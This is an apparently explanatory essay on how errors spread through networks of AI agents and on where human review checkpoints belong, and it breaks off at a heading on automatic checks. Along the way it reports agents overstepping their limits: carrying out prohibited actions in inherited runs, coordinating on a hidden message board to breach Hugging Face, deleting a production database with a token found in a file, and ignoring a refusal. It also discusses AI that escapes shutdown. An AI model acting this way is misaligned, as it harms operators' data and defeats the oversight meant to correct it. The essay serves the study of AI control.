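Suppose a shop uses one agent to record payments, another to chase debts and a third to approve new orders. If the first records a payment under the wrong customer's name, the second may send a reminder to someone who has already paid, and the third may refuse that person's next order. Each of these errors may cause further errors.

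Mathematicians call this a branching process. Let R be the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. One original error then causes R errors, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Above 1, errors can keep multiplying until there are no more connected systems to affect. The last column below assumes that the number of further errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R.

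| R | Expected total errors | Chance that one error spreads without end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an error to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. Many errors still die out past the threshold, about four in five at an R of 1.1, so a firm could see several die out and wrongly conclude that its agents were safe to connect.

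In small networks, the chance of an outbreak rises gradually as R passes 1, without a sudden jump. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted it. Adding links raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the chance of an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. When agents were twice as likely to adopt the claim, adding the same links raised R from 1.28 to 2.4 and the chance from 27% to 58%.

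The same arithmetic applies to agents that create other agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) counts only the new agents that receive authority to act, so R is the average number of helpers each agent creates multiplied by the chance that a helper gets authority. If every agent with authority creates five helpers and gives authority to 10% of them, R is 0.5 and the expected number of agents with authority is two. At 18%, the expected number is ten, and at 20% it has no limit. If each agent with authority has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, giving authority to 18% of helpers instead of 10% raises the expected number of catastrophes from 0.002 to 0.01. A firm can therefore let agents create many helpers safely if it is strict about permissions.

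### What raises R?

R depends on how many agents an error reaches, how likely each is to adopt it and pass it on, and how long the error lasts before someone corrects it.

Niu and colleagues measured the first two with six copies of the model Grok 4.3. They gave one copy a wrong answer to a made-up question and counted how many of its neighbours adopted the answer directly from it. The average was 0.67 when each copy had two neighbours, 1.33 with four, and 1.67 with five, which connected every copy to every other. A third of the neighbours adopted the error in each arrangement, so the increase came entirely from the extra links.

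Yet on the 12 of 36 questions where the researchers followed the error until it stopped spreading, it reached on average only a third of the other copies in the two denser networks. With only six copies, an error soon runs out of new ones to reach. The researchers measured wrong answers, not harm.

Cutting links can also stop agents from correcting one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that some coordinated designs reduced errors by 22.7% on average, while agents that worked independently corrected none. Niu and colleagues show that adding links doesn't change R if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, because each link then carries less influence.

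Shared memory lets one error reach every agent that reads it. Mistakes often persist within a single run, and Wang and colleagues note that memory can preserve a false assumption until another agent reuses it. A central agent that relays everyone's messages has a similar effect. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled teams of agents and found that errors spread rapidly when agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and more slowly when communication was decentralised.

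**Automatic hand-offs** can make an agent more likely to adopt an error, because the agent receives it as part of work already under way. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) told agents to continue unfinished runs that were heading towards a prohibited action. Across four set-ups, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks but in 40% to 95% of the inherited runs. The rates in inherited runs were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful action directly.

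If 40% of recipients adopt an unsafe plan and pass it on, R (the average number of agents that each affected agent affects in turn) exceeds 1 once each affected agent hands work to three others, or to two if 95% adopt it. But Wu and colleagues tested only one hand-off at a time, using runs they had constructed, and they say their results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining chain.

An operator may not know which agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues started two copies of a coding agent's test environment in separate containers, which are meant to isolate programs, and found that one could read data from the other through the default network. The test involved no AI model, so it shows only that the connection existed.

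**Copies of one model** are likely to adopt the same errors, since whatever misleads one may mislead the rest. They can also err together without communicating. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a particular error on a given day. If their errors are independent, about one agent errs each day. If they all share one fault, all 100 might err together on one day in a hundred. The average number of errors is the same, but when all the agents err together, none is left to notice the problem or take over.

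These two causes can be hard to tell apart. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face breach. It found about 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, but they may also have had common inputs or found it independently. In either of those last two cases, we could infer little about R from the number of participants.

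**Speed** raises R when agents act faster than people can correct them. Suppose an uncorrected error causes a new one every ten minutes on average. If staff correct each error after nine minutes, R is 0.9 and the expected total is ten errors. If they take 11 minutes, R is 1.1 and the expected total has no limit. A backlog of reviews could easily add those two minutes, and agents that work a little faster could have the same effect on R.

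In principle, a developer could estimate R before connecting any agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly errors will spread through the system. This method can rank systems by how strongly they spread errors, but a firm that wants to stay below the threshold also needs the actual value of R.

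### When a message goes wrong

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a single faulty message affects a team of agents. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, they dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones. The tasks included online shopping, fixing software and office work.

Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80% failed. The researchers had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, and 21% of these were silent, meaning the team of agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share varied widely by type of fault. When a message arrived with some of its content missing, 76% of failures were silent. When the final hand-off of evidence never arrived, no failures were silent, because the next agent had nothing to work with.

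The team's arrangement greatly affected how many tasks it completed when there were faults. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegated the work and checked the result. With faults, sequential teams completed 3.3% of tasks and hierarchical teams 3.2%, compared with 53.0% for teams in a flat arrangement.

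The flat team did better because it had a second route. It kept the sequential chain but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. This raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the final hand-off was lost, but by less than one point when the fault came before the two routes split. A hierarchical team with a second route might do just as well.

In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues found something close to a true threshold. They corrupted more and more of the routes by which evidence could reach the decision-maker, with 18 runs at each stage. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs while one clean route remained, and in none once every route was corrupted. Adding checks and a way to request fresh evidence didn't help at that point, because no correct evidence was left to request.

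The second route did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. They made up about half of the flat team's remaining failures, so a manager who judged that team only by its visible failures would overestimate how much safer it was than the sequential one.

The researchers deliberately inserted the faults, so the 3% and 53% don't estimate everyday reliability. Some tasks counted as failed if the evidence was missing, even when the final answer was right. The study measured task failure, so it can't show how much damage a silent failure would do.

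### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its trading software, which was not an AI agent, had no effective automatic stop. The account below comes from the findings of the SEC, a US financial regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had stopped using a piece of trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, without retesting the code. In July 2012, a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code.

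When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop when it should have. Knight's system made about four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 trades per order.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that placed orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it.

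Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse by activating the old code there too. A person who steps in without understanding the fault can therefore increase the harm.

Knight's loss came from the same fault repeating very quickly, so more time meant more bad trades. It was not a branching process, because the bad trades did not cause one another. The loss was sudden only relative to how long people took to respond. If losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after one minute instead of 45 would have limited them to about $10 million.

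### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow described similar problems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to intervene.

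Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interacting parts. He also thought an organisation couldn't fully combine the two kinds of management these systems need. Because they are complex, people on the spot must be able to investigate and improvise, but because they are tightly coupled, they also need central control and drilled responses.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems with few serious accidents. Examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their crews trained constantly, reported small errors, and kept backup people and equipment. The organisations also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by changing how they made decisions. On a carrier, rank governed routine work, but in an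 emergency the person with the most relevant knowledge could take charge, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing.

This is good evidence that organisations can make accidents much rarer. It doesn't refute Perrow, who claimed that accidents were unavoidable in the long run, not that they were frequent. His theory is hard to test because even a long safe record is compatible with it. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, which may have been partly due to luck. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the history of American nuclear weapons and found many near misses, which suggested that Perrow was closer to the truth.

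Knight's case partly supports both sides. An old setting, a relocated function and a missed server combined in a way that nobody expected, and the attempted repair spread the fault. But the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That check would have been worth having even if, as Perrow could argue, some other combination would have caused trouble for Knight later.

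Connected agents may be harder to run this way than aircraft carriers. Carrier crews learn from years of near misses on equipment that changes slowly, whereas a firm may replace the model behind its agents every few months. Agents can also finish a chain of actions before anyone with relevant knowledge arrives. But unlike the operators of a nuclear reactor, a firm can often loosen the coupling easily, for instance by delaying hand-offs between agents or keeping their memories separate.

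Perrow's theory sorts systems into broad types by their complexity and coupling, and Perrow assigned systems to those types by judgement. The theory doesn't include a level of complexity or coupling at which accidents suddenly increase. R describes one part of coupling more precisely, but it leaves out unforeseen combinations of faults.

### When nobody can correct the loss

Knight's loss was enormous, but the market carried on and other brokers could learn from it. Some harms would leave nobody able to recover. The most discussed example in AI is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down advanced AI systems that act against their interests.

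Expected harm can be a poor guide to such outcomes. Suppose one agent costs a firm €100 in every run, and another costs nothing in most runs but €1 million in one run in 10,000. Both have an expected harm of €100 per run. An insurer that covers thousands of firms could reasonably treat them alike, but a firm with €500,000 in the bank could not, because one bad run by the second agent could bankrupt it.

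An average can even rise while ruin becomes nearly certain for any one member of the group. In a hypothetical case, many firms use AI agents that increase each firm's value by 10% a year but have a 1% chance each year of destroying it. After a century, the average value of all the firms, including the failed ones, is about 5,000 times the starting figure. By then 63% of the firms have been destroyed, and after five centuries more than 99% have. Humanity is in the position of a single firm, because there are no other humanities whose gains could offset its loss.

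In the working formula, loss of control would raise the chance that nobody stops an error to nearly 100% and keep it there. Outcomes would then cross a threshold, but expected harm may not. If each increase in autonomy raises the chance of losing control by one in a million, for example, expected harm rises in a straight line. A steady rise in expected harm is therefore not reassuring when the worst outcome is permanent.

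Experience is also much less useful here. A firm can count the wrong reminders its agents send and adjust, but nobody can do that with permanent losses of control. A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If 1,000 independent runs end without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

A serious objection to giving ruin special treatment is that almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a rule against all such risks would forbid almost everything, including work that prevents other catastrophes. People also disagree about whether loss of control would be permanent. OpenAI shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a future failure might be just as reversible. That depends largely on whether an AI system could become capable enough to prevent its own shutdown. Until that is clear,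 it seems reasonable to consider the total chance of ruin over many years as well as the average loss, and to give up some benefits to keep the ability to correct mistakes.

### Thresholds in safety policies

AI developers' safety policies contain a different kind of threshold, called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a developer plans or commits to stricter precautions. Setting such a threshold doesn't show that harm rises suddenly at that level.

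On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely to follow.

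Anthropic said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed a current model meeting the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report assessed a single model, while the decision concerned where Anthropic's research is heading.

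Making decisions based on a forecast makes sense if the aim is to prepare in time, because by the time faster progress appears in test results, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't fully check the forecast. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

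The earlier dispute about this threshold shows that its exact value has little to do with harm. Zinner reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's unredacted August risk report to calculate that research had accelerated to 1.97 times its earlier pace, just short of the required 2. Nobody has suggested that the danger jumps between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic could have set the threshold at 1.5 or 3 without changing the risk, though it would have had to act earlier or later.

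AI progress could also double without starting to run away. In the branching model, if each advance leads to half of another advance on average, total progress doubles, but R is only 0.5, below the runaway threshold of 1. Real research is more complicated, and the requirement that acceleration seem likely to grow suggests that Anthropic is worried about this kind of feedback. But the doubling doesn't measure how close R is to 1.

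Faster research could still increase harm by leaving people less time to notice and correct errors. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may lose visibility into some of its own processes, making them difficult for people to understand and control. Its policy includes plans to address this by recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

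## Where should checkpoints be placed, and how often?

People can't watch everything an agent does, so whoever deploys it has to decide when to look. They can review its work at regular intervals, or check particular actions before the agent takes them. Regular reviews limit harm that builds up over time but do little against harm that happens all at once.

### The best interval between reviews

Suppose a software company's agent updates customer records all day. A review costs C, errors arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each error costs L for every hour that nobody notices it. If the company reviews the work every T hours, reviews cost C/T per hour. An error is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 hours and costs LT/2. The total cost per hour is

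C/T + λLT/2

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and infrequent reviews make the second term large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(λL))

The best interval between reviews is two hours if a review costs $20, the agent makes one error every 20 hours (λ = 0.05), and an unnoticed error costs $200 an hour. Reviews and errors then cost $10 an hour each.

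Now suppose the company gives the agent wider permissions, so that its errors do more damage per hour.

| Cost of each unnoticed hour | Best interval | Harm per hour at the best interval | Harm per hour if reviews stay two hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2 hours | $10 | $10 |
| $2,000 | 38 minutes | $32 | $100 |
| $20,000 | 12 minutes | $100 | $1,000 |

When errors become a hundred times as expensive, expected harm rises a hundredfold if the company keeps its old review schedule, but only tenfold if it pays for ten times as many reviews. How steeply harm rises as an agent gets more permissions therefore depends partly on whether oversight changes too.

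A rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. If the company's estimate is four times too high or too low, its interval will be half or twice the best one, and the total cost will be $25 an hour instead of $20.

### Borrowed from computing

Engineers have used this square-root rule for decades to protect long computations. If a computer crashes, it loses all the work since its last snapshot, but saving a snapshot takes time. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), worked out how often to save. Here C is the time needed to save, λ is 1/M, where M is the average time between crashes, and each hour of lost work takes an hour to redo. The rule then gives an interval of √(2CM) between snapshots.

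A computer that crashes once an hour on average and takes one second to save should therefore save about every 85 seconds. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have relied on Young's formula for fifty years. Daly refined it to allow for recovery time, and published a more accurate version in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006).

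Reviewing an agent differs from the crash analogy in several ways. One is that a reviewer can miss an error, while a crash is obvious. If reviews are T hours apart and each catches an error with probability q, the error lasts T(1/q − 1/2) hours on average. At a catch rate of 40%, about the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, errors last four times as long as they would with perfect reviews at the same interval. The best interval for the software company falls from two hours to one, and its total cost doubles to $40 an hour. The formula assumes that every review is a fresh chance to notice the error, which isn't true if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In that case, more frequent reviews won't help.

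Unlike computers that save snapshots, reviewers get tired. Suppose the company halves the interval between reviews from two hours to one, and the catch rate drops from 40% to 20% because the reviewer is bored. Errors would then last four and a half hours on average instead of four, despite twice as many reviews.

The error rate may also change during a run. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the exact best interval is known only when the error rate is constant, though Young's formula gives an approximation in other cases. If an agent's error rate quadruples late in a run, reviews should come twice as often there. Nobody has established whether agents' error rates rise or fall during a run, so a company would have to measure this for its own work.

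Finally, some errors go undetected for a while. A wrong account number in a supplier's record, for example, may be noticed only when the supplier complains. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* finds that when errors take longer to detect than the usual interval, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the detection time. The 2013 paper on silent errors found instead that Young's formula still holds approximately, provided that the time between errors is long compared with the time needed to detect them. Restoring a snapshot recovers lost calculations, but neither result accounts for payments made before the error is detected, which restoring a snapshot doesn't recall.

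### Experiments with the number of checks

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts Young's formula to agents that work in steps. In its model, the agent's work is checked every k steps, and if the check finds an error, the agent returns to the previous check and redoes all k steps. If a check takes as much work as c steps and each step has a small error rate ε, the spacing that minimizes total work is roughly √(c/ε) steps. The 2 in Young's formula disappears because the agent always redoes all k steps, whereas a crash destroys, on average, half the work between checkpoints.

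They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, in which the model got about 5% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the spacings they tried that needed the least work overall were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted. So a check that took sixteen times as much work was worth making a quarter as often. The prediction held even though error rates varied sharply within a chain.

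This is good evidence for the formula under ideal conditions. A program did the checking and never missed an error, and redoing a calculation removed every trace of the mistake. A person reviewing an agent that sends emails will miss some errors, and sending a corrected email doesn't undo all the effects of the first one.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested the placement of checks with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with additional checks along the way, which a model had placed to minimise the total time. Participants who found an error traced it to the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

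Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A late error leaves little work to redo, so the checks took more time than they saved.

These averages come only from trials in which the agent made an error. In a run without errors, extra checks only take time, so the saving would be smaller for a more reliable agent. The experiment also measured time, not damage. Every mistake could be fixed by redoing some steps, even if a participant found it only at the end.

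Each check took 38% less time when participants checked along the way, because they had fewer steps to consider. If a review takes longer when there is more to read, the formula should count only the part of its cost that doesn't depend on how much work has piled up. Suppose $5 of the company's $20 review pays for the interruption and $15 pays for reading two hours of records. The company pays for the same amount of reading however often it reviews, so C is $5, and the best interval is one hour instead of two.

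### Losses that take seconds

At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database in nine seconds. If a company reviews its agent every two hours, the chance that a review falls within a given nine seconds is one in 800. With reviews every 12 minutes, it is one in 80. To guarantee a review within those nine seconds, the company would have to review every nine seconds, which would cost $8,000 an hour at $20 a review. The reviewer would also have to understand the problem instantly.

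The formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an error does more harm the longer it lasts. If the harm is complete before anyone can respond, it is just as large whether the next review is in a minute or a month. Only a check before the action can prevent it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what agents do, likewise says that analysing a finished run helps with auditing and learning but can't prevent harm during that run.

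### When to check an action beforehand

A check before an action is worth making when

(chance the action is wrong) × (loss if it is) × (chance the check catches it) > cost of the check

Suppose the software company's agent is about to delete old backups. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has confused the systems and will destroy the only good copy of the company's data, which would cost $1,000,000. A reviewer would catch the mistake half the time. Review would therefore save $500 on average (0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000) and cost $20, so the company should require it.

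With the same chances, a check pays for itself when the possible loss is above $40,000. The company could sensibly require approval for an action that puts $41,000 at risk but not for one that puts $39,000 at risk, although the expected savings from checking them are $20.50 and $19.50. The rule has a sharp cutoff because the company must either check an action or not, even though the risk rises smoothly. A strict approval limit is therefore not evidence that whoever set it found a threshold in harm.

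The assumed 50% catch rate is realistic, but the rate depends on what reviewers see. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who saw a chronological log of what the agent had done approved 32.5%, and those who saw a display designed to bring out the consequences approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the consequences display could be due to chance, so most of the gain came from showing reviewers what the agent had done. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see a bad request might be less alert.

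The better information in the special display also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the conventional prompt. If each wrongful refusal costs the company $100, this adds about $8 to the cost of a check with the conventional prompt and $14 with the special display. The company should then require approval for possible losses above about $63,000 with the conventional prompt and $45,000 with the special display. The special display still makes more checks worthwhile because people catch many more of the dangerous requests with it.

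A company that decides whether to check each action separately can miss losses that add up across many small actions. Suppose an agent plans to delete 50 customer accounts because it believes they are duplicates. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong, in which case each deletion would cost $1,000. If a $20 check catches half of such mistakes, checking a single deletion would save an average of 50 cents, so no deletion would qualify for a check. But one check of the belief behind all 50 would save an average of $25. The company should therefore add up the losses from actions that depend on the same decision.

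The rule also assumes that the agent accepts a refusal, which the agent in Lemkin's trial of Replit did not. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested two newer models on 100 simulated retail cases each, running every case once with approval and once with refusal, but neither model carried out a refused action. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of carrying out refused actions could still be as high as 3.7% for each model. If an action could cost $1,000,000, it would be safer to have the database itself block it until someone approves it.

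### The plan or the irreversible action?

Having a person approve a plan before the agent starts takes little effort and comes before any damage. Although errors tend to enter early in failed runs, most of the errors in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated entered after a person would have seen the plan. Thirteen entered during task setup, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted question. Another 24 entered while an agent was choosing or revising its plans or actions. The remaining 58 entered later, when agents carried out the work, interpreted results or verified them.

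Agreeing on the task at the start can still help catch later errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge which safeguards could have caught each failure. By this estimate, an explicit agreement on the task's goal, limits and criteria for success would have been relevant to 67% of the failures, since later checks could compare the work with it. Human review would have been relevant to 33%. Nobody tested these estimates by rerunning the tasks with the safeguards in place.

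Checkpoints before irreversible actions target damage much better. Most of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found were irreversible, and many came late in long runs, well after anyone would have approved a plan. If 0.8% of an agent's actions were irreversible, as Anthropic's usage data suggest, the software company would need about eight approvals per 1,000 actions, costing $160. Approving all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and would probably exhaust the reviewer.

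Checks before irreversible actions would do little to help agents complete their tasks. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues examined, the agent was usually only reading information at the decisive step, so a person approving only irreversible actions would rarely have seen that step. Early checks mainly save work, while checks just before irreversible actions mainly prevent damage, so evidence that one kind is useful doesn't count against the other.

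It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so it might not have asked for approval even if a rule had required it to ask before irreversible actions. A company can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by deciding in advance which kinds of action need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that financial transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders each need their own explicit rule. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough.

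### When the agent's access or scope changes

A new permission can raise the loss from every later error, so checking the agent's request for one protects the rest of the run. Suppose a permission adds $1 of expected harm to each step. Refusing an unnecessary request prevents $500 of expected harm if the agent has 500 steps left, but only $5 if it has five. If the company grants the permission, it should also review the agent more often from then on, because L, the loss per error, has gone up.

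In several real incidents, the case for a checkpoint is strongest when the agent first uses new access. At PocketOS, the agent's original plan would have looked harmless, and the data was gone by final delivery. A check when the agent first used the token it had found would have come between those two points. That check must be built into the system that accepts the token, because an agent that finds a token in a file can use it without asking anyone.

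Users can also set limits before a run starts and let the agent work freely within them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this with approving actions during the run. In its initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overstepping than those who approved actions one at a time. This may be because it is hard to foresee what an agent will try. Only 16 people in this sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval, 10 to 40 points), but the study's larger sample gave a similar result.

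People who approved actions one at a time still allowed 40% of the overstepping actions they were shown. The result is a reason to be cautious about rules written by ordinary users, but it has less bearing on technical limits set by specialists, such as an access token that can't delete anything.

### When the agent is unsure

A company could have people review only the cases in which the agent reports low confidence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a trigger in its survey of safeguards. This trigger saves work only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

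*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's records, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. A person would review every verdict with confidence below a cutoff. The researchers chose each system's cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

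Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 needed. Sonnet 5's confidence was also a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing.

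Better confidence estimates don't always reduce the human review needed to meet a particular reliability target, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right, but Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen needed more because its nearest usable confidence cutoff made it considerably more reliable than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and none was a suitable cutoff, so a person would have had to review every case.

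Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but didn't measure how well people reviewed the cases. GPT-5.4 would still meet the target if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right 67.7% of the time. People do much worse than that at some kinds of review, so the percentages of human work hold only if good reviewers can be found.

This assumption and a safety margin largely explain the apparent threshold near a target of 85% reliability, where human work rose steeply and every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. The researchers chose each confidence level to beat its target by five points in the first half of the cases, to allow for bad luck in the second. A target of 85% therefore required 90% reliability, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve even if they handled every case. Better reviewers would move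 the steep rise to a higher target.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to harm, since an agent may be unsure about something trivial and confident about something disastrous. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of being wrong and would waste $10, while another has a 1% chance of being wrong and would waste $50,000. A perfect check would save $4 on average for the first action and $500 for the second. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should prioritize outputs by the chance of an error, whether they could do anything about it, its impact and the cost of checking. In its benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone and ranking by all four factors reduced exposure to wrong answers almost equally. Ranking by all four left less risk after review, but this depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers could correct.

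Reviews triggered by uncertainty would miss the errors an agent makes confidently. Some companies therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the outputs that seem safe. This won't prevent most of these errors, but it lets a company estimate how many are getting through.

### At final delivery

A check at the end suited the clinical audits because the agent only produced a report, so a reviewer could catch a mistake before any doctor acted on it. The same applies to a draft contract or to code that nobody has installed. If an agent sends messages or changes records as it works, a check at the end comes too late to prevent harm from those actions.

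It can also be hard to tell from a finished result how the agent arrived at it. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's completed work through an ordinary chat log with people who saw it laid out as a workflow. The agent's mistakes included treating a fictional place on a CV as European and failing to filter out old customer reviews before updating a spreadsheet. The groups were tiny. In one task, only two of the six people who saw the workflow correctly identified the error, and nobody who used the chat log did.

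Final review is therefore most useful when the agent's work has no effect until someone accepts it. A company can often arrange this by having the agent write drafts instead of sending messages, or propose changes to a database instead of making them.

### How companies place their checks

Most companies in the best available survey let their agents take only a few steps before a person intervened. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about the number of steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The reasons included how difficult the problems were and how unpredictable the agents' plans were.

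Companies also limited what their agents could do between checks. One agent that investigated software failures could write reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Agents that served outside customers often followed a fixed sequence of actions and needed human approval at critical steps. Companies combined short runs, narrow permissions and checks before important actions, so the survey can't show how much each contributes to safety.

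The survey also doesn't show that going past ten steps is dangerous. Some of the tasks may have been short, and nobody compared losses under different limits. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives a formula for the spacing between checks that minimises wasted work. If errors occur on 1% of steps, the best spacing is about nine steps when a check costs as much as one step, and about 62 when it costs as much as 100, which is plausible for a person's time. If companies used this reasoning when they chose to have a person check every ten steps, they seem to expect a much higher error rate, or losses well beyond the cost of redoing the work.

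Pan and colleagues collected these answers in 2025, mostly through their professional networks. Agents have improved greatly since, so today's limits may well be looser. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 30.8% of the software workers it surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and that people tended to supervise the agent less as they became more confident in it.

It is reasonable to review an agent less often as it improves, but only up to a point. If the error rate of the software company's agent falls to a quarter of its previous level, the best interval between reviews doubles, from two hours to four, and expected harm falls from $10 an hour to $5. If the company instead reviews a quarter as often, every eight hours, it saves more money on reviews, but expected harm to its customers' records stays at $10 an hour, the same as with the worse agent.

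## Can automatic checks and undo replace human approval?

A company can have software judge an agent's actions instead of paying people to approve them, or it can let the agent act and then undo any mistakes. In the working formula, an automatic check lowers the chance that nobody stops an error, and undo lowers the loss. The evidence suggests that software can already take over most routine approvals, but not the few that guard against a very large loss.

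### How Claude Code's auto mode works

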